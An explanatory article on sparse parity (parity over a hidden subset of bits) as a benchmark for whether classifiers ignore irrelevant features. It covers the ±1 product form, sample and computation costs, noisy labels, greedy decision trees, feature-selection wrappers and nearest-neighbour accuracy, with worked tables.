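# Parity over a hidden subset of bits as a test of whether classifiers ignore irrelevant features

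## The parity function, irrelevant bits and how the test is built

The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of ones and even otherwise. Parity is easy to compute but hard to learn from examples, so machine learning researchers have long used it to test classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new inputs. One version of the test checks whether a classifier can ignore irrelevant features. The label is the parity of a few chosen bits, the remaining bits are random, and the classifier is not told which are which. The classifier passes if it finds the chosen bits from the examples and ignores the others.

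*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) illustrates the problem with a light bulb in a room with n switches. Only k of the switches affect the bulb, and flipping any of those k toggles it, whatever the positions of the others. The task is to work out which k switches matter from many random settings of the switches and whether the bulb was on for each.

The k bits that enter the parity are the relevant bits. The other m = n − k bits are irrelevant bits, or distractors, and each is independent of the label and of the relevant bits. When k is much smaller than n and the learner does not know which bits are relevant, the problem is called sparse parity. N is the number of labelled examples.

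### Two ways of writing parity

With bits written as 0 and 1, the label is the parity of the relevant bits, which is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. For two bits, parity is the exclusive or (XOR), which equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

Most theoretical work uses +1 and −1 instead. The usual translation, which O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, adopts, turns 0 into +1 and 1 into −1. Parity then becomes a product. If S is the set of relevant positions, the label is

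χ_S(x) = the product of x_i over all i in S.

Each −1 flips the sign of the product, so the result is −1 exactly when the number of −1s is odd. The ±1 coding and the zero-one coding therefore describe the same function. Tables are easier to read in zeros and ones, while proofs are much shorter with products.

### A task with five bits

Suppose n = 5 and bits 3 and 5 are relevant, so k = 2 and m = 3. Here are eight examples.

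| Example | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two relevant bits can form four patterns (00, 01, 10 and 11). Each pattern occurs r times in the table, and here r = 2. Examples 2 and 3 have opposite labels because they differ only in one relevant bit. Examples 5 and 6 differ in two bits but share a label because both bits are irrelevant.

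Comparing the columns with the labels one at a time does not reveal the rule. Bits 2, 3, 4 and 5 each agree with the label in four of the eight rows, and bit 1 agrees in six. The best single predictor in this table is an irrelevant bit, but only by accident of which eight strings came up. The examples do contain enough information to find the rule, because of all the subsets of the five bits, only bits 3 and 5 have a parity that matches every label.

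The accident disappears in the table of all 32 strings. Bit 3 equals the label exactly when bit 5 is 0, and bit 5 equals the label exactly when bit 3 is 0, so each matches the label in 16 strings. Bit 1 also matches in 16, because the strings form 16 pairs that differ only in bit 1. Both strings in a pair have the same label, so bit 1 matches it in exactly one of them. The same is true of bits 2 and 4.

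The same pattern holds for larger groups of relevant bits. Suppose the label were the parity of bits 2, 3 and 5. A learner that had correctly found bits 3 and 5 and guessed their parity would be right only when bit 2 is 0, which happens in 16 of the 32 strings. It would be no more accurate than a learner that had found none of the relevant bits.

Thornton (1995), in *Parity*, calls this property statistical neutrality and shows it for three-bit parity by listing the probability of each label given each value of each bit. Every probability is 0.5. Thornton also shows that deleting a single row can destroy this neutrality. In the full 16-row table for four-bit parity, each bit value occurs four times with each label. After one row is deleted, each bit value in that row occurs three times with the row's correct label and four times with the wrong one, so all four bits slightly favour the wrong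 label for the missing row. Thornton trained neural networks of many sizes on the 15 remaining rows, and they did considerably worse than chance on the missing one.

That experiment had no irrelevant bits, so the missing row was also a pattern of relevant bits that the networks had not been trained on. Sparse parity avoids this problem when k is small and N is reasonably large, because every pattern of the relevant bits appears in training. A classifier that has found the relevant bits can then look up the answer to any new input. The remaining risk is that an irrelevant bit looks useful by chance, as in the table above.

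### Why a partly correct guess earns nothing

The general proof uses the product form. Let S and T be any two sets of bit positions, and let D be the set of positions in exactly one of them.

1. Since every x_i squared is 1, the shared bits cancel: χ_S(x) · χ_T(x) = χ_D(x).
2. Since the bits are independent and each averages 0, the average of χ_D(x) is a product of zeros, and so is 0, unless D is empty, which means S = T.

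The correlation of two ±1 functions is the average of their product, which equals the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. A correlation of 0 means they agree on exactly half the inputs. Any two different parities are therefore uncorrelated under uniformly random inputs. The label is thus uncorrelated with every other parity, whether that parity uses a single bit, only some of the relevant bits, or all of them plus irrelevant ones. In the five-bit task, for example, the parity of bits 1, 3 and 5 includes both relevant bits but agrees with the label on only half the inputs.

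Parity over a hidden subset of bits is unusually hard to learn. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that measuring the accuracy of a guessed set of bits doesn't reveal which of its members are right unless the whole set is right. With n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 sets of three. One predicts the label perfectly, and the other 9,879 do no better than chance.

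The result depends on each bit being equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose bit 5 in the small task were 0 in 70% of strings. Bit 3 equals the label whenever bit 5 is 0, so bit 3 alone would predict the label correctly 70% of the time, and a learner could identify it by counting how often each bit matches the label. The hard version of the test therefore requires drawing the bits uniformly and independently.

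### Functions that do give hints

Under most familiar rules, unlike parity, each relevant bit is correlated with the label on its own. For example, suppose the label for the same five bits is the AND of bits 3 and 5, which is 1 only when both are 1. In the full table, bits 3 and 5 each agree with the label in 24 of the 32 strings, while bits 1, 2 and 4 each agree in 16. Counting each bit's agreements separately is therefore enough to find the relevant bits, without considering pairs.

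Majority gives similar hints. O'Donnell writes the majority of three bits as

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

and the coefficient in front of each single bit is its correlation with the output. A correlation of ½ means agreement on 75% of inputs. The hint gets fainter as the number of voters grows. Lecture notes by Bun (2022), in *Central Limit Theorem and Majority*, give a total influence for the majority of k bits of about √(2/π) · √k, where influence measures how often flipping a bit changes the output. For a function like majority, in which turning a bit on can never turn the output off, each bit's influence equals its correlation with the output. Shared equally among k bits, the total comes to about 0.8/√k each. With 101 bits a single one still agrees with the majority about 54% of the time, which a learner can detect given enough examples. For a parity of two or more bits the corresponding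 figure is exactly 50%, and no number of examples will raise it.

### What the test measures

To do well on sparse parity, a classifier has to find how the relevant bits interact and ignore the rest. Ignoring the rest would be easier if the label were the AND or majority of the relevant bits, because a method could identify the useless bits by checking each one against the label. That check fails on parity because the relevant bits predict the label only jointly.

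An experimenter can separate the two abilities, at least partly, by keeping k fixed and raising m. Adding irrelevant bits doesn't change the rule. The relevant bits still have the same 2^k patterns, half with each label, so the change wouldn't affect a classifier that used only those bits. If the experimenter also holds r constant, which means using about N = r · 2^k examples, that classifier gets the same amount of evidence at every m. Any extra examples or computation another method needs, and any accuracy it loses, are then due to the added bits.

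Irrelevant bits can lower accuracy in more than one way. They can make two strings look different even when the strings agree on every relevant bit. They also increase the number of sets a method may have to search to find the relevant bits. For k = 3, there are 120 candidate sets among 10 bits and 9,880 among 40. One of these problems may affect a method badly and the other hardly at all, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself reveal the cause.

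### What an experimenter can vary

The basic settings are k, m and N. Barak and colleagues trained networks on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant, and supplied new random examples at every training step. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) instead used a fixed training set of 1,000 40-bit strings with three relevant bits, so each of the eight patterns of relevant bits appears about 125 times. There are roughly a trillion possible 40-bit strings, so a test input is almost certain to be new. In the five-bit task, by contrast, a learner could memorise all 32 strings and get a perfect score without finding any rule.

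The experimenter can also add label noise by flipping each label with some small probability, which changes the problem a great deal. Without noise, every example gives an exact equation about which bits belong to the parity, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds those bits quickly even for long strings. A few wrong labels can leave the equations with a false solution or none. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) describes learning parities from noisy labels as one of the longest-standing challenges in learning theory. Adding noise therefore prevents a method from succeeding through exact algebra, since that success would be little evidence of how the method copes with ordinary data.

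The experimenter also has to decide how long to keep the same hidden subset. Barak and colleagues draw it once at random and use it to label every example in the training run. The classifier therefore has the whole run to find the relevant bits and can store the result permanently, for instance as large weights on those inputs.

The alternative is to draw a new subset for each task. As in few-shot learning, the classifier receives a small support set of labelled examples and a query to label from them. For example, the string 00100 has label 1 when bits 3 and 5 are relevant and label 0 when bits 1 and 4 are. Over many tasks, every bit is relevant equally often (two times in five in this example), so no permanent weighting of the bits can help. The classifier can only carry over a procedure for finding the relevant bits, and success with a fixed subset is no evidence that it has learned such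 a procedure.

### From perceptrons to benchmarks

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT gave parity its place in machine learning. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they studied the perceptron, an early learning machine that decides by adding up weighted evidence from many small tests of the input. They asked what such machines can compute when each test may look at only a limited part of the input.

Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, define the order of a function as the smallest k for which the function can be computed by thresholding a weighted sum of tests that each depend on at most k inputs. AND and OR have order 1, XOR has order 2, and the parity of n bits has order n, so at least one test must depend on every bit. To prove this for parity, they note that shuffling the bits leaves parity unchanged, so the weights can be averaged over all shuffles. The weighted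 sum then depends only on the number of ones in the input, and it is a polynomial in that number whose degree is at most the number of inputs the largest test depends on. To compute parity, the polynomial must switch between positive and non-positive each time the number of ones rises by one, from 0 to n, which requires a degree of at least n. It follows that no weighted sum of the parities of smaller groups of bits can reproduce the parity of all n.

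This was a limit on what a perceptron can represent. Adding a layer of intermediate "hidden" units removes it, as Minsky and Papert knew, but no one then had a rule for training such a layer that was as reliable as the perceptron's. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) presented one in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, and XOR was an obvious first demonstration. They reported solving it hundreds of times and getting stuck only twice, then trained networks on parities of up to eight bits.

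XOR soon became the most popular learning benchmark of its day, according to Fahlman's *XOR*, an entry in a benchmark collection. Fahlman's companion entry, *Parity*, lists training times obtained by Gerald Tesauro and Bob Janssens, which averaged 95 presentations of an example for two bits and 500,000 for eight. In these benchmarks, every bit affected the label, and training normally covered the complete table. They measured how the difficulty grows with k when m = 0, but did not test whether a network could label a string it had never seen.

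The idea of hiding the subset came from computational learning theory, where recovering an unknown parity from random examples was a standard problem. The task has since become a common test for neural networks too. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses a parity of three bits to study networks that memorise their training examples long before they generalise. The relevant bits are the first three, but their position doesn't help a network that starts with no preference among its inputs. The paper uses this task because the simple rule sits inside "a much larger space of irrelevant variation".

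## Finding relevant bits when no single bit predicts the label

Knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the label, so a learner has to identify all of them together. Fairly few examples contain enough information to do this, even with hundreds of irrelevant bits, but extracting it takes a lot of computation. Many practical methods reduce the computation by judging bits one at a time. On parity, this fails if they start with no bits and add them, but it can succeed if they start with all the bits and remove them.

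### How many examples identify the subset

Suppose every label is correct and the learner knows k. It can compute the parity of every set of k bits on each example and discard any set whose parity differs from the label. The correct set is never discarded. A wrong set's parity matches the label on exactly half of all strings, so the set remains after one random example with probability 1/2 and after N random examples with probability 2^−N.

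There are C(n, k) ways to choose k bits from n, so on average (C(n, k) − 1) / 2^N wrong sets survive N examples. The probability that at least one wrong set survives is at most this average. The average drops below one at about N = log₂ C(n, k), and each further example halves it, so seven more examples bring the probability below 1%.

With n = 10 and k = 2 there are 45 possible sets of relevant bits, and log₂ 45 is about 5.5. An average of 0.7 wrong pairs still fit the data after six examples, and 0.005 after 13. With n = 1,000 and k = 3 there are about 1.66 × 10⁸ sets (log₂ ≈ 27.3), and 34 examples leave less than a 1% chance of error. Doubling the string to 2,000 bits multiplies the number of triples by about eight, which requires only three more examples.

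In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly as k log₂ n. Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal (2015), in *On learning k-parities with and without noise*, reach the same figure by noting that each example halves the number of candidate sets, unless it is a sum of earlier examples and so adds nothing new. No method can do much better, because N labels can form at most 2^N sequences and so can distinguish at most 2^N sets.

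### Testing subsets and solving equations

A computer can test 166 million triples quickly. Half the wrong ones fail on the first example and half of the remainder on the second, so a wrong triple takes about two checks on average. This search becomes impractical for larger k. Ten relevant bits among 1,000 give about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets. About 85 examples would be enough to identify the right one, but at a billion sets per second the search would take more than eight million years.

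Bhattacharyya and colleagues credit Daniel Spielman with an algorithm that needs similarly few examples but only about C(n, k/2) steps. The algorithm treats the unknown set as two halves. For k = 10, the learner computes the parity of every five-bit set on all N examples, stores the resulting sequences, and looks for two that add up to the labels. There are about eight trillion five-bit sets among 1,000 bits, far fewer than 10²³.

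Gaussian elimination can find the relevant bits without listing candidate sets. Let s_i be 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives one equation, in which the values of s_i at the positions where the example has a 1 add up to the label, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Five of the eight examples in the earlier five-bit table are enough to solve that task.

1. Example 1 is 01000 with label 0, so s₂ = 0.
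2. Examples 2 and 3 are 10010 with label 0 and 10011 with label 1. Adding them cancels bits 1 and 4 and leaves s₅ = 1.
3. Example 8 is 01101 with label 0, so s₂ + s₃ + s₅ = 0, which makes s₃ = 1.
4. Example 6 is 10100 with label 1, so s₁ + s₃ = 1, which makes s₁ = 0.
5. Example 2 requires s₁ + s₄ = 0, so s₄ = 0.

Elimination takes roughly n³ elementary steps, whatever the value of k, which is about a billion for 1,000 bits. It needs more examples, though, because it doesn't use the fact that k is small. All 2^n subsets are candidates, so by the counting argument it needs log₂ 2^n = n examples plus a few, and each irrelevant bit adds one to that number.

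Bhattacharyya and colleagues also describe a compromise due to Buhrman, García-Soriano and Matsliah. It divides the bits into t blocks and runs elimination on every choice of k blocks. At least one of these choices must contain all the relevant bits. For three relevant bits among 1,000, with t = 10, each choice covers 300 bits. The table compares the three approaches, each with enough examples to keep the chance of error below 1%.

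| Method | Examples | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Test every triple | 34 | 166 million triples |
| Eliminate on three blocks at a time | 314 | 120 systems of equations with 300 unknowns |
| Eliminate on all bits at once | 1,007 | One system with 1,000 unknowns |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues improve on the compromise by a factor exponential in k, but they still trade examples for time. When they wrote, it was an open question whether a method for this problem could be attribute-efficient, meaning that it runs in time polynomial in n and uses a number of examples polynomial in k log n. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still lists attribute-efficiency as an open question for its own algorithm, which fits parities to data.

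### What wrong labels do to each method

Elimination relies on every label being right. Suppose example 3 above had the wrong label, 0 instead of 1. The same steps would then give s₅ = 0, s₃ = 0, s₁ = 1 and s₄ = 1. This answer, bits 1 and 4, would fit all five examples, but both bits are irrelevant.

Longer strings make this worse because elimination adds many examples together, and their errors accumulate. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman prove in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of j labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^j. With 5% of labels wrong, a sum of two is right about 90% of the time, a sum of ten 67% and a sum of fifty 50.3%. With 1,000 unknowns, elimination typically adds hundreds of examples to isolate one bit, so the result is right about half the time.

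A learner can still find the correct set of bits by testing every set and keeping the one whose parity differs from the fewest labels. The correct set's parity differs from about 5% of the labels, and a wrong set's from about half. The test needs somewhat more examples than it would without noise, and one mismatch no longer rules a set out. The search is still practical for two or three relevant bits. Noise makes the fast alternative unusable, and this matters most when k is large.

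Blum and colleagues found an algorithm that partly replaces elimination. It divides the string into blocks and looks for pairs of examples that match on the last block. Adding such a pair turns that block to zeros. The algorithm repeats this on block after block until some sums contain a single 1, and the labels of those sums show whether that bit is relevant. Each round only doubles the number of examples in a sum, so the errors accumulate slowly. With 1,024 bits, the algorithm uses five blocks and sums of 16 examples, whose labels are right 59% of the time at 5% noise. That is good enough if the learner repeats the procedure and takes a vote. But each block is about 205 bits long, so finding matches takes on the order of 2²⁰⁵ examples.

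In general, the algorithm needs about 2^(n/log n) examples and a similar amount of time, up to a constant in the exponent. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* calls substantially improving that time an unresolved challenge.

Knowing that k is small helps, but known algorithms still slow down sharply as k grows. At a fixed noise rate, the method in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) needs a number of examples proportional to k log n and takes time roughly n^(0.8k). *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k, and many researchers conjecture that none exists. Finding k first would be no easier, since *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables* proves that even a rough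 estimate of k is as hard to get as the parity itself.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that a fast method that needed few noiseless examples would also speed up learning from noisy ones. A learner can guess which labels are wrong, correct them, run the noiseless method and check the result on fresh examples. The fewer examples the method needs, the fewer guesses there are to try. At 5% noise, 50 examples contain two or three wrong labels on average, and there are about 21,000 ways to choose up to three labels to correct. A set of 1,000 examples contains about 50 wrong labels, and there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 labels to correct.

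### Strong and weak relevance

So far, "relevant" has meant that a bit is part of the parity. When nobody knows the rule behind the data, researchers need a definition in terms of probabilities. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) compared four definitions in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* and concluded that relevance comes in two degrees.

A feature is strongly relevant if learning its value can change the probability of a label even when all the other features are known, so removing it always loses information. A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but can change that probability when only some of the others are known. Another feature could replace the information it carries. A feature that meets neither condition is irrelevant.

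John and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example they call Correlated XOR. It has five bits. Bit 4 is always the opposite of bit 2, and bit 5 is always the opposite of bit 3, so only eight strings are possible, and all are equally likely. The label is the XOR of bits 1 and 2. The four definitions classify the bits as follows.

| A bit is relevant if | Relevant bits | Irrelevant bits |
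|---|---|---|
| It appears in every formula for the label | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| It changes the label's probability by itself | None | All |
| It changes the joint probability of the label and the other bits | All | None |
| It changes the label's probability given all the other bits | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

None of these answers is satisfactory. A classifier needs bit 1 and either bit 2 or bit 4, but it does not need bits 3 and 5. The first and last definitions exclude both bits 2 and 4 because each can replace the other. The third includes bits 3 and 5 because each can be predicted from the other, although neither is related to the label. With two degrees of relevance, bit 1 is strongly relevant, bits 2 and 4 are weakly relevant, and bits 3 and 5 are irrelevant.

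John and colleagues derived the second definition from an earlier proposal that relevant features are those whose values vary systematically with the category. It fails in Correlated XOR because no bit changes the probability of a label by itself. Each value of each bit occurs in four of the eight strings, two with each label. The definition also fails in ordinary sparse parity, which has no copied bits and where the other three definitions all give the right answer. Kohavi and John (1997) note in *Wrappers for feature subset selection* that it misses the relevant features of a parity whenever all inputs are equally likely.

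In ordinary sparse parity, every relevant bit is strongly relevant. If a learner knows bits 1 to 4 of the five-bit task, the label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 until bit 5 determines it. The irrelevant bits never change the label's probabilities, and no bit is weakly relevant because the bits are independent. Adding copies of relevant bits would change the test, because a classifier could then discard a relevant bit and use its copy without losing accuracy.

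### Why greedy trees and forward selection stall

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time, and the result of each test determines the next. The standard programs for building trees (ID3, its successor C4.5, and CART) are greedy. They choose the feature that best separates the labels by itself, split the examples by its value, and repeat the process within each group.

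On parity, only chance can make one bit look better than another, as it did for the irrelevant bit 1 in the earlier table of eight examples. The more irrelevant bits there are, the more likely the tree is to test one of them first. If there are two relevant bits and the tree happens to test one, the other then predicts the label perfectly within each group. But each test roughly halves the examples available for the next, so the tree can make only about log₂ N tests along any path before it runs out of examples.

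*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that when the label is the XOR of two bits, the number of examples a greedy tree needs grows exponentially with the total number of bits. For any δ between 0 and 1, a greedy tree trained on at most 2^(δ(n−1)/2 − 2) examples of n bits has an expected squared error at least 1 − δ times the error from always predicting the average label. With 101 bits and δ = ½, a tree trained on 8.4 million examples still has at least half the error of that constant prediction. Testing all 5,050 pairs of bits would find the right one from about 20 examples.

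The size of the bound makes sense if the tree effectively chooses its tests at random. With 8.4 million examples, a path through the tree contains about 23 tests, and 23 bits chosen at random from 101 include neither relevant bit about 59% of the time. The same work proves a somewhat weaker bound for ensembles of greedy trees, so averaging many trees does not solve the problem.

Looking further ahead helps. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses XOR data to show that a tree builder can find the relevant pair if it evaluates two successive tests together. For a three-bit parity, it would have to evaluate three tests together, because no pair of bits predicts the label either. Looking k tests ahead amounts to searching through sets of k bits again.

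Forward selection has the same weakness. It begins with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves accuracy, stopping when no addition helps. On a parity of two or more bits, no single bit improves accuracy, so the search stops before adding any. Kohavi and John saw forward selection fail even on a rule where single bits do correlate with the label. Their data had ten bits, and the label was 1 if at least three of seven particular bits were 1. That is true of 77% of strings, and no single bit improved on always answering 1. Forward selection therefore chose no features and scored 77%.

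Kohavi and John then let the search continue through more unsuccessful steps before stopping. It found the seven bits after evaluating 193 of the 1,024 possible subsets, partly because three of the seven bits already improved accuracy. Allowing more unsuccessful steps would help much less on parity, where every subset missing one or more relevant bits scores no better than chance.

### Searching every small subset

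Almuallim and Dietterich's FOCUS algorithm, from the early 1990s, avoids greedy choices by searching exhaustively. It checks single features, then pairs, then triples, and stops at the first set that determines the training labels, meaning that no two training examples agree on all its features but have different labels. FOCUS then passes the chosen features to ID3, which builds a tree from them.

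FOCUS does not assume that the rule is a parity, so it needs more examples than the subset test described above. A set of k bits has 2^k patterns, and a rule can give each pattern either label, which makes 2^(2^k) possible rules. A wrong set of bits passes if any of these rules fits the examples, so the learner needs about 2^k extra examples to rule out accidental fits. For three relevant bits among 1,000, the requirement rises from 34 examples to 42. The number of extra examples depends only on k, so adding irrelevant bits still raises the total only slightly. Langley and Sage's *Pruning Irrelevant Features from Oblivious Decision Trees* describes comparisons on randomly chosen Boolean rules in which irrelevant features hardly affected FOCUS but considerably reduced the accuracy of ID3.

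The search takes a lot of computation when k is large, and one wrong label can make FOCUS reject the correct set. John and colleagues also criticize FOCUS for selecting the smallest sufficient set. Given medical records that include social security numbers, it would select the number as its only feature, because no two patients share one. A tree built from that feature would fit the training data perfectly but be useless for new patients.

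John and colleagues distinguish filters, which select features before learning begins, from wrappers, which run the learning algorithm on different subsets of features and compare the results. FOCUS is a filter, as is Relief, which scores features by comparing neighbouring examples. A wrapper estimates accuracy by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the training data and testing on it. This lets it choose features that suit a particular learner. Naive Bayes, for example, treats features as independent once the label is known, so it would score 50% on parity even if a filter gave it exactly the relevant bits.

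### Starting with every bit and removing the useless ones

A wrapper can also use backward elimination, which starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose absence does the least harm. On parity, this can show whether a single bit matters, because all the other relevant bits are still present. If the classifier predicts well before a bit is removed, removing a relevant bit reduces its accuracy to chance, while removing an irrelevant bit does no harm and often helps.

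John and colleagues used a data set called Parity 5+5, in which five of ten bits are relevant. They trained ID3 on 100 random examples and tested it on all 1,024 strings. Its error rate was 50%, no better than guessing, but fell to 0% with backward elimination.

In notes on the data file, Kohavi explains that 100 examples are enough once the learner has found the right five bits. Those bits form only 32 patterns, so each occurs about three times in the training data.

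The first irrelevant bit is the hardest to remove because the classifier starts at chance, but small changes in accuracy could provide a clue. Suppose a simplified learner stores 100 different ten-bit strings with their labels. It gives each held-out string the label of a matching stored string, or guesses if there is no match. When it uses all ten bits, nothing matches and it scores 50%. If it ignores one irrelevant bit, each held-out string has about a 10% chance of matching a stored one, always with the same label, so accuracy rises to about 55%. If it ignores a relevant bit instead, any match has the opposite label, and accuracy falls to about 45%. Each correct removal creates more matches, which makes the next irrelevant bit easier to identify.

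With 15 irrelevant bits instead of five, the chance of a match at the first step would fall from 10% to about 0.01%, so 100 examples would give this learner almost no clue. A learner that also uses partial matches may do better, but adding irrelevant bits would still weaken its first clue. The result on Parity 5+5 shows that backward elimination can solve parity when the irrelevant bits are few and the examples reasonably dense. That result comes from one training set, and John and colleagues warn that their cross-validation estimates varied a lot, which sometimes caused a search to stop too early.

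Backward elimination also helped when a feature was misleading. In another data set, CorrAL, the label depends on four bits, while a fifth matches the label 75% of the time and a sixth is random. Greedy trees test the fifth bit first and then have too few examples in each group to find the real rule. Backward elimination cut C4.5's error rate from 18.8% to 0%.

### Measuring the cost of irrelevant bits

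In 1994 Langley and Sage measured how many more examples different methods need as the number of irrelevant bits grows. Their algorithm, OBLIVION, uses backward elimination to choose the features in an oblivious decision tree, where every test at the same level examines the same feature. Such a tree is equivalent to a table with one row for each pattern of the features it includes. OBLIVION starts with all the features, tries removing each one, and keeps the most accurate result. It repeats this until every removal would reduce the estimated accuracy. Its running time grows with the square of the number of features, so it avoids the combinatorial search of FOCUS.

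They compared OBLIVION with C4.5 and with nearest neighbour, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. They recorded how many training examples each method needed to reach 95% accuracy on a separate test set, with zero to nine irrelevant bits.

| Method | Growth in examples as irrelevant bits are added |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Exponential on a variety of rules |
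| C4.5 | Linear on conjunctions, apparently exponential on parity |
| OBLIVION | Apparently linear, whatever the rule |

Each bit in a conjunction (an AND of several bits) is correlated with the label, so C4.5 can choose the bits one at a time. The irrelevant bits did little harm when the rule was a conjunction, so the contrast between C4.5's two results supports the explanation that its difficulty comes from the interaction between relevant bits. The later proof about greedy trees confirms exponential growth for XOR.

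The evidence for OBLIVION is weaker. Langley and Sage call their results preliminary, and nine irrelevant bits are too few to establish that growth stays linear. Their plotted curves are also for a rule that only resembles parity, in which the label is 1 when three relevant bits are all 1 or all 0. No single bit predicts that label, which is enough to mislead a greedy tree, but pairs of bits do. If two of the relevant bits differ, the label must be 0, and if they agree, it is 1 half the time. Under three-bit parity, no pair of bits helps predict the label. Always answering 0 is also right for 75% of inputs under the plotted rule, so a method needs less improvement to reach 95% accuracy than it would under parity.

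OBLIVION did not outperform C4.5 on any of the six natural data sets Langley and Sage tried, where interactions of this kind may have been rare. Its advantage over nearest neighbour on the artificial data is easier to interpret, because the two methods predict in the same way. When an input matches no row of its table exactly, OBLIVION uses the closest training examples, measuring similarity only on the features it has kept. Langley and Sage point out that this is nearest neighbour with some features ignored. The difference between linear and exponential growth in their experiments therefore came from removing the irrelevant bits before comparing examples.

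## Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods that count every bit equally

A classifier that compares whole strings counts a difference in an irrelevant bit as much as a difference in a relevant one. The simplest way to compare two strings is by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. In the five-bit task, for example, 10010 and 10011 have different labels but are at distance 1. The nearest-neighbour rule assigns a new string the label of the closest stored example, breaking ties at random.

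Irrelevant bits make a very close neighbour more likely to have the right label, but they also make very close neighbours rare. With a fixed number of examples, the rarity soon affects this rule's accuracy far more as the number of irrelevant bits grows.

### The accuracy of a neighbour at distance D

Suppose the nearest stored string differs from the query in D positions. Each relevant bit among them flips the parity, so the two labels match exactly when an even number of the D positions are relevant. Because the examples are random and the distance treats every position alike, all sets of D positions are equally likely, and the accuracy is the share of these sets that contain an even number of relevant bits.

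With ten bits, two of them relevant, the counts are as follows.

| Distance D | Sets of D positions | With neither relevant bit | With both relevant bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 45 | 28 | 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 120 | 56 | 8 | 53% |
| 4 | 210 | 70 | 28 | 47% |
| 5 | 252 | 56 | 56 | 44% |

The accuracies then repeat in reverse order. A string that differs from the query in all ten positions differs in both relevant bits, so it always has the right label. But nearest neighbour rarely uses such distant strings.

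In general, the accuracy is the sum of C(k, j) · C(m, D − j) / C(n, D) over all even j. For long strings this is close to ½ + ½(1 − 2D/n)^k, where D/n is the share of differing bits. Blum and colleagues use the same expression for a sum of k noisy labels, with the error rate in place of D/n. A neighbour that differs in a quarter of its bits has the right label about 63% of the time if two bits are relevant, 56% if three are, and 52% if five are.

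### Why close neighbours become rare

If m of the n bits are irrelevant, a neighbour at distance 1 has the right label with probability m/n, because the one differing bit must be irrelevant. With two relevant bits, this probability is 80% for strings of ten bits, 90% for 20 and 95% for 40. With no irrelevant bits, the neighbour always has the wrong label. For example, in Thornton's experiment with a missing row of four-bit parity, all four strings one bit away from the missing row have the wrong label.

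A neighbour at distance 1 is useful only if the training set contains one. The strings within a given distance of the query form a Hamming ball. The ball of radius 1 contains the query and the n strings that differ from it in one bit, so it holds n + 1 of the 2^n possible strings. Each additional irrelevant bit adds one string to this ball but doubles the total number of possible strings. The training set needs 2^n/(n + 1) random examples for the ball to contain one on average. That is about 93 examples for 10 bits, 50,000 for 20 and 27 billion for 40.

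Larger balls grow faster with n, but any fixed radius eventually has the same problem. The ball of radius 2 contains 56 strings when n = 10, 211 when n = 20 and 821 when n = 40. A ball of radius d grows roughly as n^d, while the total number of strings doubles with every bit. If N stays the same, the nearest example must therefore be further away as n grows. The next table gives the result for 100 random examples and two relevant bits, averaged over the possible distances to the nearest example.

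| Bits | Irrelevant bits | Median distance to the nearest example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 77% |
| 20 | 18 | 5 | 64% |
| 40 | 38 | 12 | 57% |
| 100 | 98 | 38 | 53% |

With five bits, most queries have an exact copy in the training set. With 100 bits, the nearest example differs from the query in about 38 positions, compared with about 50 for a random example, so the nearest example is hardly more informative than any other.

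With two relevant bits, 80% accuracy requires a neighbour that differs in no more than about 11% of positions. For long strings, the number of examples needed to find a neighbour that close roughly doubles with every two bits added. Langley and Sage saw this exponential growth in their experiments.

### Which stored strings would be enough

Nearest neighbour fails on random training examples because their irrelevant bits differ from one another, and those differences can outweigh a difference in a relevant bit. If the training set were instead just four strings, one for each pattern of the two relevant bits, and all four had the same irrelevant bits, the query's irrelevant bits would add the same amount to all four distances. The nearest string would then always have the right pattern, so nearest neighbour would make no errors, however many irrelevant bits there were.

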